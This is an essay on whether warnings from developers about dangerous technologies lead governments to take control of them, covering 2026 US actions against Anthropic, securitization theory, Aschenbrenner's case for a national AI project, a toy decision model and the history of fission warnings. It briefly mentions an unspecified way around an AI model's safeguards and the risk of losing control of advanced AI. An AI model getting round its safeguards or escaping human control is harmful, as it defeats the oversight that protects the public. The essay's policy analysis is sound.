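# When developers' danger warnings lead to state control instead of caution

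## What does it mean for a danger warning to lead to state control?

A danger warning is a statement, public or private, that a technology could cause large-scale harm, made by people who build or study it. Physicists gave governments such warnings about nuclear fission, and AI companies give them now. People who warn often hope for restraint, meaning limits on developing or using the technology that also bind the state imposing them. Governments have sometimes instead made the work secret, decided who may do it, or taken it over for their own purposes. Similar disputes have arisen in cryptography, biology and toxic chemistry, though in several it is hard to tell how much the warning mattered.

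On June 4, 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X a list of signs that an AI lab is trying to get itself nationalized. In the version Outlook Business quotes, the lab compares its technology to nuclear weapons, threatens half of white-collar jobs, warns that self-improving AI could end humanity, and then races ahead anyway. "In other words," Sacks wrote, "you want the government to save us from... you." He was answering Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its co-founder Jack Clark and the head of its research institute, Marina Favaro, had just written that AI might soon design and train its own successors, and had suggested a temporary slowdown in frontier development, the work on the most capable models.

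Sacks was mocking the labs and did not want the outcome he described. A day later, he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Still, his list includes a claim we can check against history, that developers give the state a reason to step in when they call their technology a threat to everyone and keep building it.

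The list also mixes danger warnings, in the sense used above, with forecasts of lost office jobs. Much of the pressure for public ownership in June 2026 was about jobs and money. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, told other executives that momentum was with "people who want to nationalize" the labs. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Karp's main complaint was about companies that credit AI for their layoffs. That kind of anger can lead to calls for a takeover even when no one fears a catastrophe. So the useful cases are those in which officials were reacting to the large-scale harm itself.

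### Four responses

A state can ignore a warning, or consider it and proceed anyway. In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The United States carried out such an attack two months later.

A government can respond to a danger warning by restraining itself. In 1969, after years of lobbying by biologists, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limiting his own government's arsenal.

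After a danger warning, a government can impose state control, meaning that it controls who may do, see or publish the work while the work stays in private or academic hands. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which the company still owned.

Or it can appropriate the technology, taking it, its makers or its results into the state's own service. Albert Einstein, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilard, told President Roosevelt in 1939 that uranium might make a new type of bomb possible; by 1942 the US Army was running a project to build one. (Einstein had asked for government attention to the research, not for restraint, which matters when one counts this as a warning that went wrong.)

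These responses combine and follow one another. With fission, appropriation came first, then a 1946 law controlling nuclear information, and some restraint only with the 1963 test-ban treaty. With AI, control and state use have overlapped within a single month. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Commerce Department issued its order, which covered the newer Mythos 5, on June 12.

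Whether the NSA's use counts as appropriation depends on whether the developer can refuse. An intelligence agency is a customer if the company is free to decline its terms, but a company that cannot decline has in effect been conscripted. The line is blurry in practice, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude was about where to draw it.

### The instruments of control

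State control of private companies comes in degrees, and nationalization in the ordinary sense, where a government takes ownership of a company, is the most extreme. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will increase its control in stages. Officials would first demand to see what the labs are doing, then set conditions on what they may release, then bring them into classified and military work. They would seize the labs outright only if those steps failed, or after a crisis. Growing government control over private companies without full ownership is commonly called soft nationalization.

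Reporting duties are the mildest form of state control. They require a developer to tell the government what it is building or what has gone wrong, and the developer loses little except privacy about its own work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

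Pre-release review lets officials examine a product before the public gets it. It delays the developer and, if the reviewer can refuse, takes away the developer's decision to release. Trump's June 2, 2026 order keeps such review voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, and that the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Review seems to have become stricter in practice than the order requires. By December a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, proposed requiring approval before any advanced model's release, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged that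 this would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

Export controls require a license before a company passes certain goods or know-how to foreigners, so a company can lose foreign customers. US rules can also treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the company may have to keep some of its own staff from working with it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order of June 12 covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees, and gave no specifics of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis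 is a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was new. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks after suspending it, once the department had relaxed the controls.

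A secrecy order is a US government order that forbids an inventor to publish or otherwise disclose the invention described in a patent application. The government does not grant the patent until the order ends. It can impose an order even on someone who took no government money and never held a government job.

Classification goes further by making information a state secret that only people with government clearance may see. A developer whose work becomes classified no longer chooses which colleagues can read it. US officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the legal category of restricted data makes secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so in principle a physicist working alone at home can write down something that the law forbids her to show anyone.

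All the instruments described so far limit what a developer may do or say, whereas the Defense Production Act can compel it to work. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. That could be one of the heaviest demands placed on AI companies, though Biden's reporting rule, one of the lightest, rested on the same act.

A government can also exert control by excluding a company's products from its supply chains. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation Arab News mentions in its report on the June order, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). A company with this label loses defense business, and other contractors can be deterred from working with it. The company keeps control of its technology, but the government can use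 the threat of the label to bargain over how that technology may be used.

An equity stake gives the state part of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, a say in decisions. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington held stakes by November 2026. One is Intel, where the government became the largest single shareholder in August 2025 with 9.9 percent. Proposals for AI companies vary widely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a 5 percent stake in the leading companies, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take 50 percent of the largest firms through a one-time tax payable in shares, and Lichtenberg notes that the stake would come with voting rights and board seats.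 Sanders wants the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans, which would give it power over safety as well as a share of the profits.

Full ownership gives the state all remaining control, including custody of the models and the final decision on who may use them and for what. Some people argue that the danger itself justifies this. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. The Cairo Review considers a sudden takeover unlikely, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

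These instruments are ordered from mildest to strongest by what the government can formally take under each, which may not match the damage they actually do. The export letter took two products away from every customer in one evening, while Intel kept selling chips with the government as its largest owner.

### Who is warning

The historical cases mix warnings from three kinds of people, and the differences affect what one can conclude.

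Developers know the work best and can stop their own part of it. They also have money and reputation at stake, which makes their motives easy to question. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said that Anthropic did not want a pause and had its coming stock market listing in mind. Outlook Business quotes him calling the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". Even if he is right, an insincere warning can still lead a government to act, so sincerity matters much less for predicting what the state will do than for judging the company.

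Outside scientists, such as the biologists who lobbied Nixon, study a danger without building the technology that causes it. They have less to gain from a state takeover, and they don't have the technology, so a state that wants it must get it from someone else.

State agencies also issue warnings, often while asking for authority. If an agency had already decided that a technology was dangerous, a developer's warning may have played no part in the state's later decision to control it. Companies can also influence agencies. In December 2026 the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards, and Hashim and colleagues link this to new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

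The June export order shows how hard it can be to tell whose warning led to state control. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business, not Anthropic, alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things. Yet Anthropic had earlier kept a Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in the wrong hands, and the Review argues that a lab which does this has "already conceded the central premise behind state control". On that view, Anthropic's own warning helped justify state control, and Amazon's prompted the order. The published facts are consistent with this but do not establish it, since the government has not given its reasons.

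### Two questions for each case

A warning has backfired only if it changed what the state did and the result was less cautious. Either half can fail.

The order of events is weak evidence that a warning led to state control. Trump spoke warmly of taking stakes in AI companies the day after Sacks's post, when Anthropic's warning was all over the news, but Altman had first pitched him the idea in early 2025, according to NOTUS reporting that Ma cites. The stake in Intel did not need a danger warning. Better evidence would be officials citing the warning in their own records, or having no other source for the information in it. It also helps to know whether the same state left a similar technology alone when nobody warned about it. Securitization, a theory from international relations, suggests why a warning might lead to state control. It holds that presenting an issue as a threat to survival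 makes exceptional measures seem justified.

Whether state control came "instead of caution" depends on the comparison. The result can be compared with what the warner asked for or with what would probably have happened without state control, and the two comparisons may lead to different conclusions. Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". In June the government used that kind of power against the company without such a process. The order was stricter toward the public than the company thought justified, so by one measure it was the more cautious course. But it applied only to foreign nationals and did not limit what US agencies could do with the same models, so it was not restraint.

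Secrecy makes the comparison even harder, because classifying a dangerous method can keep it from terrorists and rival states but also from independent scientists who might otherwise notice that the government's own program is unsafe.

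## Why would a state answer a warning by taking the technology?

A developer who warns officials that a machine could destroy a city also tells them that its owner would have that power. A government that fears its rivals may care more about the power than the danger. Whether it takes the technology or gives it up depends on whom it thinks it is protecting and what it expects its rivals to do.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

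Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In an interview with Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan said that a security issue involves a threat to the existence of something that a group of people values highly, and that it need not be military.

The 1998 book calls the person who makes the claim the securitizing actor. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) adds that this speaker is usually a minister, a government or some other member of an elite, because an audience will probably believe such people about threats. The referent object is what the speaker wants to protect, often the state. If the audience rejects the claim, as E-International Relations explains, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move" and the securitization has failed. If the audience accepts it, the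 government can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or detention without trial, that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics.

So the theory is about persuasion, and the danger need not be real, or larger than other dangers that people tolerate. Gideon Futerman, an existential risk researcher who has applied the theory to AI, compares two cases. If a country builds a coal plant near its border and the smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens a year, nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile that kills five, the neighbor may seriously consider bombing the launch site.

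Developers who warn of danger rarely speak directly to everyone who must be persuaded. A scientist or a company persuades an official, who then has to persuade a president, a legislature or the public, and the official can change what is said to be in danger. Suppose a physicist says that a new weapon threatens civilization. A minister who believes this may tell the cabinet that the weapon threatens the country if an enemy builds it first. Both are sincere, but the minister has turned a reason for an agreement not to build the weapon into a reason for a crash program to build it.

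A similar difference appears in American writing about AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and the press, labeling passages with thirty codes and counting which codes occurred together. Most of the technical organizations presented AI as a threat to humanity that needed a coordinated global response, while the government texts were more divided. Some named an adversary and urged immediate action, which the two researchers associate with secrecy and unconstrained power. Others treated AI as a source of possible future harm that regulators could manage with monitoring and safety margins. President Biden's 2023 order was mostly of this second kind, with "risk" and "regulation" as its leading codes. A government text's language seemed to depend on which department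 or agency wrote it.

That is a small sample, and the study covers what people wrote, not what governments later did. Still, if agencies differ this much, which one hears a warning first may matter a good deal.

The theory's originators thought it better in the long run to move issues out of emergency mode and back into ordinary bargaining, which Wæver called desecuritization. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, recall that Wæver was partly answering scholars who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security issues. He thought they had not considered how "us-and-them" thinking would affect the politics of those subjects.

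### Protecting a nation or protecting everyone

Securitization can also concern something larger than one state, which Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritization. In the Cold War, for example, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, so the larger scale does not guarantee restraint. The version that matters for danger warnings aims to protect all of humanity, and it is hard to bring about. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that the theory had mostly dealt with states and similar groups because they can easily portray one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole international system. No body can declare an emergency for the human species the way a national government can for its own citizens.

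Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, centered his work on this difficulty. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) argues that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. His doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why the great powers have agreed that some dangers, but not others, threaten everyone and require extraordinary action.

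Sears compared ten attempts to persuade the great powers, three in detail and the rest more briefly. In each, he looked at how people presented the danger and whether the great powers came to agree that humanity's survival was at stake and mattered more than their other concerns. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue described a threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, but states then did too little to reduce or neutralize the danger.

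By this standard the attempts succeeded, at least partly, on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests). They failed on international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI. In the major failures Sears found two competing views of the danger. The first was that the technology threatened humanity, so states had to restrain themselves together. The second was that a rival who got ahead threatened the nation, so the nation had to get ahead. When governments took the second view, they competed and often made the danger worse. With atomic energy, the great powers treated losing an arms race as a more pressing threat than the weapons themselves.

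Other scholars would classify some of these cases differently. Belfield (2023), a colleague in Sears's field, asks in the memorial essay *Nathan Sears* whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union cheated on it and ran the largest biological weapons program in history. He also suggests that Sears left out the limits on missile defenses, a good example of great-power cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are harsher in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, where they say that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They think earlier studies overlooked the role of time, since calling a threat existential means telling people that humanity's time may run out.

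Part of this disagreement is about what should count as restraint. If restraint has to bind the states that impose it, non-proliferation is a weak success, because it mostly limits countries that do not yet have the bomb.

A more serious problem is that Sears's definition of failure already includes a bad outcome. Futerman at first wrote that national securitization was therefore dangerous by definition, but accepted that he had put it badly when readers objected that a definition can't prove facts about the world. The claim needs evidence that the national framing came first and changed what governments did. Causation could easily run the other way, since a government may start talking about national survival because it has noticed that a technology wins wars. Great powers could stop using the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without losing their place in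 the military balance, which they might have lost by giving up the atomic bomb. A comparison of ten cases can't easily separate the effect of the framing from that of military usefulness, because the two tend to go together.

The timing of a warning also affects how states respond. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. According to its author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, leaders did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity when it was new. Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely understood, governments had built their defenses around the weapon and could not easily give it up. Florian Rabitz also thinks that states struggle to cooperate on new technologies in general, because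 the effects are uncertain and some states are much better placed to exploit them. Cooperation should get easier as the uncertainty fades, but by then societies depend on the technology. On this reasoning, a developer's early warning reaches governments before they are convinced of the danger, but if the developer waits for proof, governments may already be committed to the technology.

Even if the humanity framing prevails, states may not show restraint. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, which compares debates about military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that apocalyptic visions increasingly favor risk management and non-proliferation over disarmament or preventive bans. Those policies can leave the technology with the states that already have it. Hobson and Corry worry that powerful governments could pursue their own interests in humanity's name, since somebody has to decide what humanity needs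 and how to protect it. A government could then take control of a dangerous technology and say, perhaps sincerely, that it was acting for everyone.

### The argument over "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known case for a national project to build advanced AI. In his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", he predicted that AI would soon automate AI research itself, and that vastly superhuman systems would follow quickly. He did not think private companies could protect such systems from foreign spies or be trusted to command them, so he argued that the US government would have to become involved, in an effort he called "the Project".

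Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of advanced AI seriously, and safety was part of his reason for wanting a lead. He argued that if the United States were one or two years ahead of China, rather than only a month or two, it could take an extra six months for safety work at the critical moment. He believed that, with that margin, researchers could solve the technical problem of keeping AI systems under human control. He also hoped that a clear American lead would persuade rivals to accept a deal.

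Futerman, drawing on Sears, replied that Aschenbrenner was promoting the same framing that had blocked restraint before. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly meant the risk from AI itself, while three referred to a race with China. He also quoted the essay's claim that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Word counts are a crude measure, but the essay does present a rival government as the main enemy.

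Futerman mainly doubted that a government would ever use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being ahead, they have reason to keep going however far ahead they are. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Scientists who want to slow down also tend to lose influence once the work becomes secret. Futerman added that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner thought it might, a rival that anticipated this would have a reason to attack first.

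He also accused Aschenbrenner of presenting a choice as a forecast. A national project on that scale needs huge sums and priority over other goals, and it would get them only if people like Aschenbrenner persuaded the government that the country's survival was at stake. Aschenbrenner had said little about pausing beyond remarking that it was clearly "not the way".

Several readers doubted that Futerman had a workable alternative. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had wrongly treated a national project as inevitable, but still thought it more likely to be the best course. Another asked what remained if neither a pause nor a shared effort to protect humanity was politically likely, and suspected that some outreach to national security officials was unavoidable. Futerman answered that governments had acted together on the ozone layer, that halting advanced AI would disrupt far fewer people than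 deep cuts in fossil fuels, and that AI companies could hardly deny a danger they had publicly acknowledged. He also pointed to ordinary measures that don't require an emergency, such as technical standards and safety tests. He admitted some sympathy for the objection that there might not be enough time, and was pessimistic about a second Trump administration.

I don't expect the history to settle this. Futerman's examples are good reasons to doubt that a leading state will slow down voluntarily, which is a serious weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan, but they don't show that China and the United States could agree to stop.

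### Attention and race talk

A warning can also draw a government's attention to something it had overlooked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), used the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm faces an enormous number of possibilities, most of them useless, and experts narrow the search when they show great concern about one. Trying to hide the idea can have the same effect, because people infer that a secret is worth having. Bostrom was thinking of adversaries, but a defense ministry looking for weapons can learn from experts' fears in the same way. The hazard is small if the ministry was already watching the field.

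In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful discussion and cooperation and may cause the race it describes. A real race would tempt competitors to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. Developers who say that their technology is dangerous and that a rival country will soon have it therefore give the government both a reason for caution and a reason to hurry.

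### A worked illustration

A small model shows how those reasons can pull against each other. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and no government is known to decide this way. A state chooses between taking a technology and restraining itself. The two choices are worth:

Taking it: (1 − p)A − pD − c

Restraint: −q(L + pD)

Here A is the advantage of possessing the technology, p the chance that possessing it leads to disaster, D the damage from that disaster and c the cost of taking the technology. If the state does not take it, a rival gets it anyway with probability q. The state then suffers a loss L from being behind and still faces the same disaster, now caused by the rival, with probability p.

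With A = 10, D = 100, c = 2, q = 0.5 and L = 20, taking the technology is worth 8 − 110p and restraint is worth −10 − 50p. The two are equal at p = 0.30, so the state takes the technology if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 30 percent. Taking it has a positive expected value only when p is below about 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.30, the state expects to be worse off with the technology than if nobody had it, but takes it anyway because it fears being left behind.

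Whenever q is at most 1, the threshold is (A − c + qL) / (A + (1 − q)D). The table lists it for four cases.

| Case | A | L | q | Chance of disaster above which the state holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A warning triples the stakes | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Rivals are mostly bound | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Higher stakes, rivals mostly bound | 30 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

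Suppose officials initially put p at 0.2, and a developer's warning raises their estimate to 0.6. If the stakes stayed the same, they would switch from taking the technology to restraint. But if the warning also convinces them that the technology is three times as valuable to have and three times as damaging to lack, the threshold rises to about 0.73, above their new estimate, so they still take it.

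Warnings that stress a technology's power therefore encourage a state to take it. Warning that nobody can control the technology encourages restraint only if it pushes p past the threshold, which is lower when an agreement or other constraint can bind rivals. Without such a constraint, fear of disaster may have no effect. With the starting numbers, once q exceeds 0.85 the state takes the technology even if disaster is certain, because it expects a rival to cause much the same disaster.

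In the model, the state holds back only because the disaster would hurt it too, not out of concern for humanity. So Sears's two framings don't always have to compete, because a government thinking only of its own citizens can choose restraint if it believes the danger is real and can trust the limits on its rivals.

The model's assumption that everyone has the same chance of disaster favors restraint, because governments often think themselves more careful than their enemies. If the state puts a rival's chance of disaster at 0.5, its own threshold in the starting case rises from 0.30 to about 0.39. Aschenbrenner's reasoning is similar. The model also assumes that taking the technology makes a state safe from its rivals, which favors taking it. Those rivals may instead respond by building their own, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared.

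The state in the model also decides only once, whereas real governments can take a technology in small steps, each of which looks tolerable. If each step carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, fourteen steps carry a slightly more than even chance. Governments also have choices in between, such as leaving a technology in private hands under license while their own agencies use it.

In a real government, the departments that would have to clean up after a disaster may not be the ones deciding whether to take the technology. An intelligence agency might gain money, authority and better tools from having the technology while bearing little of the damage, so its own A would be large and its own D small. If that agency also advises the president on how dangerous the technology is, the decision may reflect its interests more than the country's.

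Officials may also doubt the warner's motives, but they will probably not doubt every part of the warning equally. A company can demonstrate what its technology does, and officials can try it themselves, but they have to take the forecast that it will one day escape control partly on trust. A suspicious official may therefore discount p and leave A unchanged, which makes taking the technology look better.

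## What happened when physicists warned governments about fission?

Between 1934 and 1942, physicists in Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union told their governments that atomic energy might make an enormously powerful weapon. Most wanted their government to investigate or build the weapon, often because they feared that an enemy would build one first. Pleas for restraint came mainly from 1944 onward, when the United States already had a bomb project. The fission record can therefore show which warnings moved officials and how much say the physicists who gave them kept afterwards, but it cannot show that asking for caution makes a state seize a technology.

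### A patent on a chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Berlin when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron, an uncharged particle, could break into an atom's nucleus and free two more neutrons, each of those might do the same to another nucleus, and the energy released would grow with every step. He applied for a patent in 1934. In *William Lanouette's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014), Szilard's biographer recounts that Szilard told the British Army he had a weapon that would make warfare obsolete. The Army thanked him but did nothing, and the War Office saw no reason to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty agreed to keep it secret in 1936, almost as a courtesy to an Oxford physicist who had taken up Szilard's case.

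Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explained Szilard's use of a patent to Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, and Szilard expected that military experts would then have to read it and might pay for experiments. Grace was less sure of his motive in her later study of Szilard. She concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military, according to *New report*, the summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with the study.

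The officials who ignored Szilard had fair reasons. In 1934 an informed reader could reasonably have taken him for a crank. Nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that behaved as he described, and fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, had not been discovered. Wellerstein points out that Szilard's patent mixed one good idea with several wrong ones and that no experiment supported any of them.

### Keeping fission out of the journals

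Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Szilard saw at once that it might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and early in 1939 he began asking physicists not to publish on it. This was the closest he came to restraint before the war, but he meant to hold back only Germany and wanted the Allied side to keep working in private.

American, British and Danish physicists agreed to withhold their fission results from publication, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, head of the leading French group, refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, Smyth wrote that Joliot-Curie apparently refused because one physicist had sent a letter to an American journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* on March 18 and April 22, 1939. The second paper gave the number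 of neutrons released per fission as 3.5, which was too high by one but still pointed to a chain reaction.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that German officials and scientists held a secret meeting on fission a week after the second French paper. Grace went further and concluded that the publication caused several powers to start weapons programs. That probably overstates the French papers' influence. According to Ord, Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, so German scientists might soon have learned of the idea even if the French had not published.

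Szilard's campaign did better on the second attempt. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Editors sent it fission papers they were unsure about publishing, a few physicists read them, and Breit told the editors whether to print. Smyth stressed that the arrangement was voluntary. The secrecy probably hurt the German effort. Physicists at Columbia University found in 1940 that graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than they had thought, which made it useful for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded them not to publish. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had meanwhile decided that graphite was unsuitable. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, that left him needing heavy water, which Germany did not have.

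Wellerstein traces the Army's wartime secrecy back to individual physicists who withheld their own papers. Journals then began screening everyone's papers, a civilian government agency took over the screening, and by 1943 the Army was running the system. The people who set up the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war.

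### A letter to the German War Ministry

Two days after Joliot-Curie's second paper, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Ministry. They said that recent work in nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". They named no rival and did not ask for limits. Harteck later said that he had wanted research money, which the military had and universities lacked.

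Another physicist, Georg Joos, alerted the Education Ministry in the same month, and his letter led to the meeting of April 29. The army soon had its own project, and after the war began it brought in Germany's leading nuclear physicists. The state had quickly appropriated the research, but the project stayed small. In a report of February 1940, Heisenberg left out the bomb and focused on the engineering difficulties. By 1942 the German authorities had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

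Popp, de Klerk and Reed have since concluded from the American project's costs and staffing that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if an aggressive, coordinated project had begun by about mid-1940. The German government had received the plainest promise of military advantage, yet it never made the effort that might have secured it. Officials need to believe in the advantage and think they can have it in time before they will make such an effort.

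### Einstein's letter and a slow committee

Columbia's George Pegram made the first approach to the US government in March 1939, when he arranged for Fermi to speak to the Navy. The Navy asked to be kept informed. That July Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner went to see Albert Einstein, whose name would get more attention than theirs. The visit led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt.

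*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (Einstein, 1939) is milder than its reputation. Einstein wrote that a new source of energy was almost certain, while extremely powerful bombs were "conceivable" but "much less certain". One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that the president appoint someone to stay in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and find money to speed up experiments. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph. Without drawing a conclusion, he reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

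Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to him that October. Roosevelt appointed a committee of two military officers and Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), one of the officers, Colonel Adamson, told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The committee's first spending was $6,000 for materials, which took until February 1940 to arrive. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

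Einstein later called his letter to Roosevelt "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He was too hard on himself, judging by what the government did in the next two years. It agreed to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible, and by 1941 its advisers thought that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth pursuing during the war.

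### Two British documents

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, wrote the warning that comes closest to a modern developer's dilemma. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that a uranium bomb would be practically irresistible as a weapon. They also thought Britain might not want to use it, because radioactive material spread by the wind would kill large numbers of civilians.

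Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls recommended that Britain build the bomb despite the dangers they had described. All the relevant theory was in print, so they thought Germany might already be working on one, although it was also quite possible that nobody there had seen how to do it. They warned that no shelter would protect a population and argued that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Since production took time, they wanted Britain to start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. They also asked for strict secrecy, because a rumor might lead a German scientist to the same idea.

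The government formed a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea, but at first barred Frisch and Peierls from it because they were technically enemy aliens. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with more skepticism than belief. By July 1941 it had concluded that a plant costing about £5 million could supply material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, and it asked that the work be given the highest priority.

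The committee firmed up the estimates and also changed the argument for the bomb. Sixteen months earlier, Frisch and Peierls had proposed it as a deterrent against one particular enemy. The committee recommended it for its concentrated destruction, its effect on enemy morale and the number of bombing flights it would save. Members expected the effort to be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. The general part of their report has no counterpart to Frisch and Peierls's doubt about killing civilians.

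### The American decision

Briggs received the British findings and put them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States that summer to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence of the University of California about the findings, and Lawrence took up the cause in Washington.

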